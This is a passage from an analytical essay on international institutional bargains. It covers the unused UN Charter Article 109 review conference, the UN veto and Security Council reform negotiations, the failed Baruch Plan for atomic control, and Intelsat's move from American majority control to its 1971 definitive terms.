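The Assembly could not agree on a date. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, reads "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of recording that governments had not agreed to proceed. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the US delegation to that session, predicted outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but also reservations about deciding at that time from Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and "neutralist" members. Australia and New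 Zealand, two Commonwealth countries, had led the attack on the veto ten years earlier.

The United States mainly wanted to stop the veto from applying to the admission of new members, a change the Soviet Union would not accept. On 14 December 1955 the Assembly admitted sixteen states under a compromise between the two blocs, which probably removed much of the American interest in a conference. Other governments could see that any amendment would need Soviet ratification, and that the Soviet Union opposed even holding a review. A conference in those years would have led to a public quarrel, with very little chance of a new text.

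The committee kept the question open for another twelve years. Sharei's *Reviving Article 109* (August 2026) lists six occasions between 1957 and 1965 when the Assembly renewed the committee's mandate without setting a date for the conference. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that the Soviet representative told the committee that the main task was to make states comply with the Charter, and that nothing justified reviewing it. Kurt Waldheim of Austria introduced a draft that would keep the committee in existence but set no deadline for another report. Canada asked whether a single member could summon the committee. The chairman answered that any member could request a meeting, and that the Secretary-General would then consult the others and convene the committee if that seemed desirable. Nobody voted against the draft, and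 seven members abstained. The Assembly adopted it, and the committee stopped meeting.

Article 109 ensured that the proposal for a review conference would come to a vote, but it included no provision for what would happen if members voted yes and then failed to choose a date. By default, no conference was held. The committee consisted of the entire membership, so it had no authority separate from the governments that were hesitating.

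Some of the preparatory work for the conference continued after the plan to hold it lapsed. The UN Secretariat had begun its *Repertory of Practice*, an article-by-article record of how UN bodies apply the Charter, partly to help governments with the 1955 decision, according to a later United Nations note. In the 1967 resolution, the Assembly told the Secretariat to continue the series. Colombia reopened the subject of Charter review in 1969, and the Assembly set up a new committee on the Charter in 1974, which became a permanent Special Committee a year later. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page, the committee's original task included considering suggestions that might not require amending the Charter. It still meets, most recently in February 2026.

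### The amendments that permanent members ratified

While the committee waited for better circumstances, the Assembly amended the Charter through the ordinary procedure in Article 108. According to the United Nations yearbook, the Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's development work, from 18 to 27. Both changes took effect on 31 August 1965. A second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council, to 54 members, took effect in September 1973. States have not amended the Charter since.

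Sharei reports that China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote for the larger Security Council in the Assembly, while France and the Soviet Union voted against it and the United States and Britain abstained. Less than 21 months later, all five had ratified it. They also ratified the enlargement of the Economic and Social Council, which none of them had voted for.

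Sharei attributes the reversal to pressure during the ratification period. UN membership had more than doubled since 1945, mostly through decolonisation, and President Lyndon Johnson gave that growth as his main reason when he asked the Senate to consent, which it did by 71 votes to 0. According to Sharei, the Soviet Union had come to rely on the UN for managing crises and did not want to stand alone against nearly all its members. He concludes that a permanent member's vote in the Assembly does not reliably predict whether it will ratify.

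The case supports that conclusion, but it doesn't extend to the veto. The Soviet Union had previously refused to discuss amendments while Taiwan held China's seat, so its vote in 1963 was partly about that dispute. More importantly, the permanent members lost little by the amendment. They kept their seats, their vetoes and their reserved enforcement right. Enlargement diluted their votes only in that all five together now needed four elected members to pass a resolution, instead of two.

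Enlarging the Council did affect any future review, because the Assembly had to bring Article 109 into line with the new membership. The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1965) replaced "seven" with "nine" in the first paragraph, which sets the number of Council votes needed to call a conference. Even this correction took two and a half years to come into force. France, the last permanent member to ratify, did so in October 1967, but the last of the 83 ratifications needed came from Botswana in June 1968. Under the 1945 numbers, the elected members needed at least one permanent member's vote to call a conference. There are now ten elected members, so together with the Assembly they can call one even if all five permanent members object.

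### Changes made without amendment

States have also altered how the veto works without changing the Charter. The earliest change was the practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Its legal basis long seemed uncertain, and in the UN General Assembly's 1955 debate, *Proposal to call a General Conference*, one delegate was still asking whether an abstention blocked a decision. The International Court of Justice settled the point in 1971, when it held that members had generally accepted the practice. The practice narrowed the veto slightly, because a permanent member must now attend and vote no to block a decision. The permanent members accepted it easily, since it also lets them allow a decision without endorsing it.

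The Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 was a larger challenge. The Soviet delegate had ended his boycott of the Council, so the United States could no longer expect the Council to act on Korea. The resolution lets the Assembly meet in emergency session within 24 hours if a veto prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including the use of force. The Council can call the session by a procedural vote, which can't be vetoed, or a majority of UN members can request it.

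Two crises in late 1956 show how much the Assembly could do under Uniting for Peace. After Britain and France vetoed Council action over the invasion of Egypt, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and the two governments withdrew. Heavy financial pressure on Britain from the United States probably mattered more than the Assembly's vote. In the same weeks the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but the Soviet Union faced no comparable pressure and the troops stayed. In 1962 the International Court of Justice confirmed that only the Security Council can require states to take coercive action. Uniting for Peace therefore ended the Council's monopoly on recommending a collective response and made vetoes more politically damaging, but a permanent member can still prevent binding enforcement.

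The most recent change affects only the political consequences of a veto. In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of every veto. The state that cast the veto can explain itself there, but the Assembly cannot overturn it. Robin Collins, a Canadian UN specialist who took part in a debate published as Peace Magazine's *Article 109 Coalition* (2026), praises this rule for making the veto politically harder to use. There is no sign yet that the rule deters anyone. By Sharei's count, permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most in any year since 1986.

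France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to suspend the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal has 118 supporters, but France is the only permanent member to have committed to it. The Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, and Collins would instead extend that rule to enforcement decisions. This would remove a real part of the reserved right and undo the compromise reached at Yalta, and the permanent members show no inclination to accept that as a mere reinterpretation.

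### The fifteen-year offer

The main negotiations on the Security Council now take place outside Article 109, in a series of Assembly meetings that began in 2009. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, want permanent seats for themselves and for Africa. Their most important concession is that new permanent members would not use the veto for fifteen years, after which a review would decide whether they should have it. They put this concession into a draft resolution in 2005 and have kept it since.

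The offer removes an immediate objection, since many states think more vetoes would make the Council even less able to act. But the new permanent members would accept inferior status now in exchange for a later review, as the smaller states did in 1945. What the review could deliver depends on how the amendment creating the seats is drafted. If it withholds the veto, granting the veto later will take another amendment, which any of the present five can block by refusing to ratify it. If it formally gives the new members the veto and they only promise not to use it, they will need no further amendment to start using it, and everyone else must trust them to keep the promise.

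States without permanent seats have a different reason to worry. Article 108 requires ratification by "all the permanent members", without naming them. Unless the drafters changed those words, new permanent members would gain a veto over future amendments as soon as they took their seats. Even if a review after fifteen years found that they had performed badly, they could veto any amendment to remove them.

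Some critics of the Group of Four's offer think it gives new permanent members too little, while others oppose adding any. Egypt told a June 2026 meeting that two permanent African seats with the veto were the only way to redress the continent's historical exclusion, according to the machine transcript, the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* (2026). The African Group wants members either to abolish the veto or to extend it to new permanent members. Accepting the Group of Four's terms would mean taking a lesser form of permanent membership and relying on the current veto holders to improve it. Italy spoke for a group that includes Argentina, Canada, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey and opposes any new permanent seats. It argued that only periodic elections keep Council members accountable.

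States agree more on having a review clause than on what it should do. At the same meeting, the Nordic countries wanted the negotiators to record agreement that any reform must include a review by a fixed date. Italy's group reported that several states would oppose a clause that could be used to make gains piece by piece. Neither position specifies whose consent a change would need after the review.

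The negotiations had produced no common text by 28 July 2026, when the Assembly carried them over to its 81st session, which opened in September. In the United Nations' *107th Plenary meeting, 80th session* (2026), the Group of Four claims that 119 members support adding both permanent and elected seats. Even if that count is right, it is ten short of the 129 votes an amendment needs in the 193-member Assembly, and many of the 119 disagree about the veto.

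### Can the easier vote still be used?

Some campaigners think the Assembly could call a review conference under the easier voting rule in Article 109(3). With today's membership, that would take 97 votes in the Assembly and seven in the Council, compared with 129 and nine under the ordinary rule.

Sharei argues that the paragraph remains in force. The Assembly decided in 1955 that a conference "shall be held", no later vote withdrew that decision, and the committee was last instructed to remain in being. On this view, the procedure began properly and is unfinished, so members can still complete it under the same rule. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Upholding the San Francisco Promise* (2018) also sets out a strategy for reactivating the paragraph.

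The wording of Article 109's third paragraph counts against them, because it ties the easier vote to a proposal on the agenda of "that session", meaning the tenth. In 1955, American officials told their delegation that calling a conference in other years required a two-thirds vote. When the Assembly amended Article 109 a decade later, it left the third paragraph's requirement of seven Security Council votes unchanged because, according to the UN's published introduction to the Charter, the Assembly and the Council had already acted on that paragraph. Sharei can reply that they acted on it only in part, since they never fixed a date. That supports treating the 1955 decision as a continuing political commitment, but it is a weak basis for applying a special voting rule seventy years later.

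Even if the campaigners won the argument, they would gain little, because any change to the Charter would need 129 ratifications, including those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. If 100 governments called a conference by relying on a disputed reading of the Charter, they would still have to win over the others, who could cite the dispute as a legal reason to stay away.

### The campaign for a conference in 2030

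The Article 109 Coalition describes the harder route in its own material. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) lists possible subjects for a review conference, including Security Council reform, a UN parliamentary assembly and a climate council. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the General Assembly would vote in 2027 to call the conference, which would meet in 2030 after preparations.

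Several governments have spoken in favour of a review conference. Brazil, India and South Africa jointly urged one in November 2024. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in September 2025 and that Romania has since called for invoking Article 109. Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to prepare amendments and promised to propose them in September 2026. Germany has only called the initiative interesting. Haner also counts 148 countries that have called for UN reform, but not all governments that want reform want this conference. Italy's group and China, for example, both insist that the existing negotiations are the only legitimate place to discuss the Council.

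By early October 2026 the Assembly had not voted on calling a conference. The related business before its 81st session is the continued Council negotiations and the annual report of the Special Committee on the Charter. The coalition therefore has about a year to increase its declared supporters from fewer than ten to 129.

Some people who want reform fear a conference would do harm. Douglas Roche, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, belongs to the coalition but opposes holding one now. In the Peace Magazine debate he warned against "too abrupt an action that could lead to a more fractured UN". He thinks trying to remove the veto while the organisation is short of money and under attack from the United States could provoke a fatal backlash. Collins objects that the effort would be wasted, because under Article 109 the permanent members could still veto any changes at ratification.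 Bellion-Jourdan believes better preparation could reduce these risks, and that holding the conference would be a success in itself.

Roche feared more for the organisation than for its founding text. A hostile majority could not remove the Charter's ban on the use of force, for example, because that would require the same ratifications as removing the veto. But a conference could adopt a popular amendment that one permanent member refused to ratify. States that had waited since 1945 for a revision would see it fail publicly, and some might leave. The San Francisco delegates had accepted that members could do so.

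## The Baruch Plan: a bargain the Soviet Union refused

Less than a year after signing the UN Charter, the United States asked for an exception to the Security Council veto, which its Senate had required. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

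Under the proposal, the Soviet Union would have accepted an unequal position at first in exchange for equality later, as the smaller states had done in San Francisco. But the Soviet Union had a better alternative than they did, because it could build its own bomb. It tested one in August 1949.

### The American offer

Baruch started from a report completed in March by a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the committee's expert consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous plant. A government that opened such a plant would then be visibly breaking the rules,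 whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so no single state would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

The report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch instead demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" in his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He listed five offences, from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the authority, and left governments to agree on the penalties. He argued against the veto on grounds of speed. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Security Council. He wanted the exception to the veto to cover only atomic energy.

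Baruch also wanted the treaty to let the line between dangerous and harmless activities change as science advanced. This resembles an adjustment, although he did not say who would make it. The Soviet Union cared most about American disarmament, which Baruch promised without giving a date.

### What each side would have risked

Baruch said that once an adequate control system was in "effective operation" and punishments were in place, bomb production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty's terms. He left the stages for later negotiation, but his conditions imply roughly this order.

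| Step | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough information to explain its proposals | Little or nothing |
| Ratification and creation of the authority | Its veto over atomic punishments, and more technical information | Its veto over atomic punishments |
| Survey of uranium and thorium | Secrecy about its own supplies | Secrecy about its supplies, and control over foreigners' access to its territory |
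| Transfer of mines and plants | National control, as far as each stage required | Its independent route to a bomb |
| Controls fully effective | Bomb production, existing bombs and remaining know-how | Nothing further |

The survey was the most dangerous step for the Soviet Union. Baruch described it as worldwide, so on paper it applied equally to both countries, but the United States would still have had its bombs after revealing its uranium supplies, while the Soviet Union would have lost some of the secrecy that was one of its few protections. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism at the time. In a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, he said the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He objected that the plan asked it to reveal this information before the United States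 decided whether to continue.

Inspectors' findings could also have given the United States a list of Soviet targets. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb programme, and American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities.

The United States would have taken risks at both the beginning and the end of the plan. At the beginning, technical disclosures could have helped Soviet scientists, who in 1946 were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. Even the size of the American stockpile was a useful secret, since the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. At the last step, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Baruch estimated that if the Soviet Union then seized a plant, the Americans would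 have about a year to respond.

Baruch did not say who would decide that one stage was complete and the next could begin. The authority's charter was to either fix the stages or set out how to move between them. But he made the American contribution subject to "our constitutional processes" and to controls "becoming fully effective, as we finally work it out". Whatever the charter provided, the United States would have kept its bombs until the end and could have refused to hand them over. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss to themselves.

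The plan would therefore have abolished the written veto that five states held over enforcement, while leaving the United States with an unwritten power to stop the bargain before meeting its own obligations. An earlier American proposal, which the State Department took to Moscow in December 1945, was slightly more flexible. It allowed work on a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete, which would have made it harder to use one unfinished stage as a reason to stop everything.

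### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet delegate to the commission, answered on 19 June. Evatt, who had led the fight against the veto in San Francisco, chaired the meeting, and his delegation summarised the speech that evening in a cable, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). Gromyko proposed a convention under which states would promise not to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all stocks within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work on policing and sanctions.

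Under the Soviet proposal, states would punish violators under their own laws. A July press report, Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, says the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied with examples of earlier weapons bans that had failed. The Australians noted that Gromyko stressed unanimity on 19 June but did not explicitly mention the veto. The Soviet Union soon made clear that it wanted the veto to apply to atomic matters as well.

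Gromyko's order of events shifted most of the risk to the United States. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check whether the Soviet Union, which had none to destroy, was making its own.

Soviet leaders later became somewhat more willing to accept controls. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes this change using cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Within a month, Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the proposal. The Soviet Union submitted detailed control proposals in June 1947. In 1948 it stopped insisting that the United States disarm first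 and offered to let prohibition and control take effect at the same time.

The Western majority rejected these offers. The official Soviet history reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive presents the rejections as proof that Washington never wanted disarmament, but it is partisan and doesn't explain how the later proposals would have worked. The two sides still disagreed about how far international control should extend and whether to introduce it gradually. According to a New Zealand government report in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegation wanted control over every stage of production to begin at the same time, and found the majority's plan unacceptable partly for that reason.

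### The vote and the Security Council

Baruch submitted his proposals for the commission's first report on 5 December 1946, and Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Nine days later, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported a General Assembly resolution on disarmament. It placed atomic control "within the framework of the Security Council", but said a separate convention would give the control bodies their powers. The Soviet Union could read the first provision as preserving its veto, while the United States could read the second as avoiding it.

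The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An article in the next day's New York Herald Tribune, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, says that the text included Baruch's ban on vetoing punishments and that Gromyko again objected to it. The New Zealand report quotes a broader recommendation that no government should be able to veto the control agency's work.

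The vote took place in the commission, where the two abstentions could not block the report. Van der Merwe and Hadshar mistakenly attribute the plan's failure that day to a Soviet veto, and Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council. The chairman sent the report to the Council on 31 December. The Soviet Union could veto it there, so the ten votes in favour did little to get the plan adopted.

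Gromyko set out his objections there on 14 February 1947. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American proposals one-sided and accused their supporters of trying to secure a monopoly for one country. He complained that the proposals postponed prohibition "for an indefinite period of time" because a broad system of controls had to be built first. He had offered a convention eight months earlier. He was willing to continue work on inspection, but not to delay prohibition until it was finished.

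In March the Council asked the commission for a second report, but it never put the Baruch Plan into effect. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

### Why the plan failed

Soviet officials consistently objected that the United States would disarm last, if at all. Pravda asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process. Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. These were public attacks on a rival, but Wallace reached a similar conclusion from inside the American cabinet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues that explains the refusal in the same way, and argues that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks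 in one country's technological lead.

This objection described an especially severe commitment problem. By the time the United States was due to give up its bombs, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources and placed its programme under international control, so it would have been less able to retaliate if the United States kept them. Better staging might have helped, for example if the United States had surrendered some bombs in return for each Soviet disclosure. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied both sides, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

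The loss of the veto is a weaker explanation, at least where punishment is concerned. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to make so much of it. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whether or not the Council had voted. If they were unwilling to fight, removing the veto would not change their minds. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

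The veto did matter for the authority's ordinary business. The ten to nothing vote in December showed how few allies the Soviet Union had. Skobeltsyn thought that an international control organisation would probably be American in practice. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped a majority from ordering an intrusive inspection or declaring a stage incomplete. Zaidi and Dafoe record this fear themselves, so their dismissal of the veto is convincing for war and punishment but not for the years of routine decisions that would have come first.

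Some historians suspect that Baruch never wanted agreement, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that he designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. They offer other motives for his changes to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, including protecting the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word, keeping private companies in the nuclear industry, and making the plan recognisably his own. Truman had chosen him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, which also explains the tough terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda, and they describe Soviet motives in much the same way. That makes American sincerity doubtful, but it doesn't show that Baruch wrote the terms to have them refused.

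Stalin's determination to have a bomb would have defeated any plan. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In his Wilson Center essay, Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, partly to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

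The crash programme alone does not prove this, since a government that hoped for an agreement might still have built a bomb in case the talks failed, and the United States also continued its programme throughout. Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was Stalin's reason, his determination to build a bomb came partly from distrust of the American promise, and a more believable promise might have weakened both. But Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and seems to have had little fear of an arms race, and a better sequence of stages would not have changed either attitude.

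Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and that only very different historical circumstances could have led to international control. For example, they mention that Stalin might have died in late 1945 and been succeeded by more accommodating leaders. Under Baruch's terms, those leaders would still have had to open Soviet mines and laboratories to inspectors before the United States gave up any bombs.

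## Intelsat: American control with a date for renegotiation

In 1964 the United States led in communications satellites, a technology its allies could not yet match, as it had led in the atomic bomb in 1946. The allies accepted unequal terms. An agreement of 20 August 1964 created a shared global satellite system, soon known as Intelsat. It gave the United States a majority of the votes and put an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), in charge of running the system. It also required the members to begin negotiating permanent terms by early 1969. Those terms took effect in 1973 and ended the American majority and, after a few years, Comsat's management.

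In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) tell this history to propose Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, drawing on work by Hugh Slotten and other historians. The treaty texts and American government papers support most of their account, but not their figure for the American vote or their claim that negotiating with Europe as a group suited the United States.

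### Why the United States wanted partners

President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, Kennedy asked his aides what could be done, and the report he received recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar give two further motives. The government hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them, and it expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a system for the rich countries that made most of the calls.

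The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed other governments' cooperation to run a global service. A call between continents needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled who could build one on their territory. Governments also allocated radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

The US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of diplomatic papers, includes the American position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964. The objectives in the position paper include a single global system, foreign investment in it, and "US political and technological leadership". The paper also describes a simpler alternative, in which European countries would rent channels and the United States would keep the most managerial control. The United States was willing to discuss shared ownership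 if enough European countries wanted to invest, and it considered some European participation desirable if the system was to be commercially viable.

### Why European states accepted American control

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. The Rome paper estimated that it would be several years before any European country could launch a communications satellite on its own rocket, and that a competitive system was many years away.

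The Europeans improved their position by negotiating together. Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time, but in March 1964 Ambassador Ortona replied for the European conference that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". Nine days later the State Department announced that an American delegation would come to Europe in April. MacAskill and Hadshar say that negotiating with a bloc was faster and therefore suited the United States. That may have proved true, but State Department papers show that Comsat resisted negotiating with a bloc and that the Europeans resented this.

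The United States gained control partly by promising later revision. The Rome paper said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the first one. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, all parties expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

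Comsat News (1969), Comsat's newsletter, later attributed the interim terms to less political causes: technology was changing quickly, and nobody could foresee everything that would matter. Koremenos similarly argues that states use short agreements as insurance against uncertainty. Uncertainty and the expected shift in power probably both mattered, but only the expected shift explains why one side wanted a long interim period and the other wanted guarantees about how it would end.

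Soviet diplomats heard the American plan in Geneva in June 1964 and called parts of it discriminatory. They questioned why telephone traffic should decide who had majority control. The Americans answered that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and later set up its own, much smaller system, Intersputnik.

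### The voting arithmetic of 1964

Each member had a quota, which fixed its votes on the governing committee and its share of the costs, initially estimated at $200 million. The negotiators based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. They counted long domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American quota.

The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61.0%. The European members together had 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 2.2% for Italy and 2.0% for Switzerland. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, had 8.5% between them.

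When new members joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. The founders would therefore always keep at least 83% of the votes, and the American share could not fall below

61.0 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

MacAskill and Hadshar put the United States' starting share at 60.1% and its floor at 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9, which would have let the United States lose its majority. The 60.1 seems to be 61.0 with the last two digits swapped.

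Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass or defeat them alone. Other members still had to attend, because a quorum required at least 8.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. The others could not meet without the United States, because they had 39 votes and a quorum took 69.5.

A stricter rule applied to fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, user charges, large contracts, launches and Comsat's fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which meant 73.5 votes under the original quotas. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the choice of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches. The lower margin applied only to the first experimental satellites and the basic global system, a restriction MacAskill and Hadshar omit. The United States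 still needed the full 12.5 for anything built later.

The annex shows which coalitions could pass a decision at the start.

| Supporters | Votes beyond the American 61.0 | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
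| United States, Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Every member except the United States | 39 votes in all | No | No |

A united Europe could at first block any of the fourteen matters, because the United States could find only 8.5 votes elsewhere. If Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States, the other European members could no longer block a decision. Where the lower margin applied, Europe could delay a decision for 60 days, but after that it needed help from Canada, Australia or Japan to stop it.

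New members also weakened Europe's position, since they reduced its quotas while the required margins stayed the same. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the 12.5-point margin it needed, even if every European member objected. As Intelsat grew, the European states therefore had more reason to want new terms. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so these figures describe what members could threaten to do.

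Comsat cast the American votes, and as manager it also drew up the budgets, recommended the satellites and selected the contractors. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval, but the other members were judging proposals from a company that held 61% of the votes.

### A deadline for talks, but not for agreement

Under Article IX, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to keep the organisation open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

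Article IX did not specify how far American control should fall, and it required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. Under Article XV, the 1964 terms continued until new ones came into force, so the default favoured the United States. The agreement also did not state how many members had to accept the new terms. Just before the 1969 conference, Comsat (1969) pointed out in a draft that the interim agreements did not define when the new terms would be in force or what would happen to members that left.

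The deadlines still improved on Article 109 of the UN Charter, under which the General Assembly could decide to hold a review conference and then never set a date. Article IX specified which government had to call the Intelsat conference and when.

### From the American proposal to the 1971 agreement

Serious bargaining began before the conferences. In October 1967, sixteen months before the first one, the United States sent the committee a proposal that would have tied votes to actual use of the satellites, capped any member's vote at 50% and required a two-thirds majority on all substantive questions. The proposal appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The United States was offering to give up its majority, but it would have kept its veto, because a member with half the votes can block a two-thirds majority. It also wanted Comsat to remain manager.

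The committee submitted its report in December 1968. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a November memorandum from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, had already discussed voting and a European proposal for a regional satellite as issues for the coming talks. When the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, Intelsat had 67 members, according to Comsat, compared with the 19 states listed in the original annex.

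That conference ended in March by setting up a committee to reduce the number of competing proposals. At a second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. The United States had wanted both countries in the 1964 negotiations to balance Europe, and they now helped design the terms that reduced American power. The final conference began on 14 April 1971 and agreed on a text in May. The new agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim agreement had, and entered into force in February 1973, three years later than planned.

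| | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposal, 1967 | Definitive terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61.0%, with a floor of about 50.6% | Based on use, at most 50% | Based on use, at most 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's vote plus 12.5, or 8.5 in some cases | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
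| Could the United States block them alone? | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the votes | No |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat, under a contract open to renegotiation | Comsat for six years, then an international staff |
| Separate civilian systems | A single global system as the aim, with no procedure for others | Domestic satellites, after a decision by the governing body | Domestic and international systems, after consultation |

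MacAskill and Hadshar emphasise the 40% cap, but the cap alone would have left the American veto in place. If the United States cast 40% of the votes against a proposal, the remaining 60% would fall short of the two-thirds needed to pass it. The definitive agreement (INTELSAT 1971) removed the veto by also allowing the Board of Governors to act if all but three of its members voted in favour, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it could block a decision only if at least three others also withheld their votes. The same rule applied to the quorum, so the United States could no longer prevent a meeting by staying away.

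The cap applied to votes but not to ownership. If the United States accounted for half of all use, it would own and finance half of the system while casting 40% of the votes. The other governors would divide the excess votes equally. All member states also gained an assembly in which each had one vote, but on most policy questions it could only give its views or make recommendations.

Comsat lost its position in stages. The 1971 agreement gave it a management contract that ended six years after entry into force, in February 1979. At first Comsat reported directly to the board, and Intelsat's secretary general could not supervise it. A director general took over its supervision by the end of 1976. Because the contract had a fixed end date, this part of the revision did not depend on another negotiation that the United States could stall.

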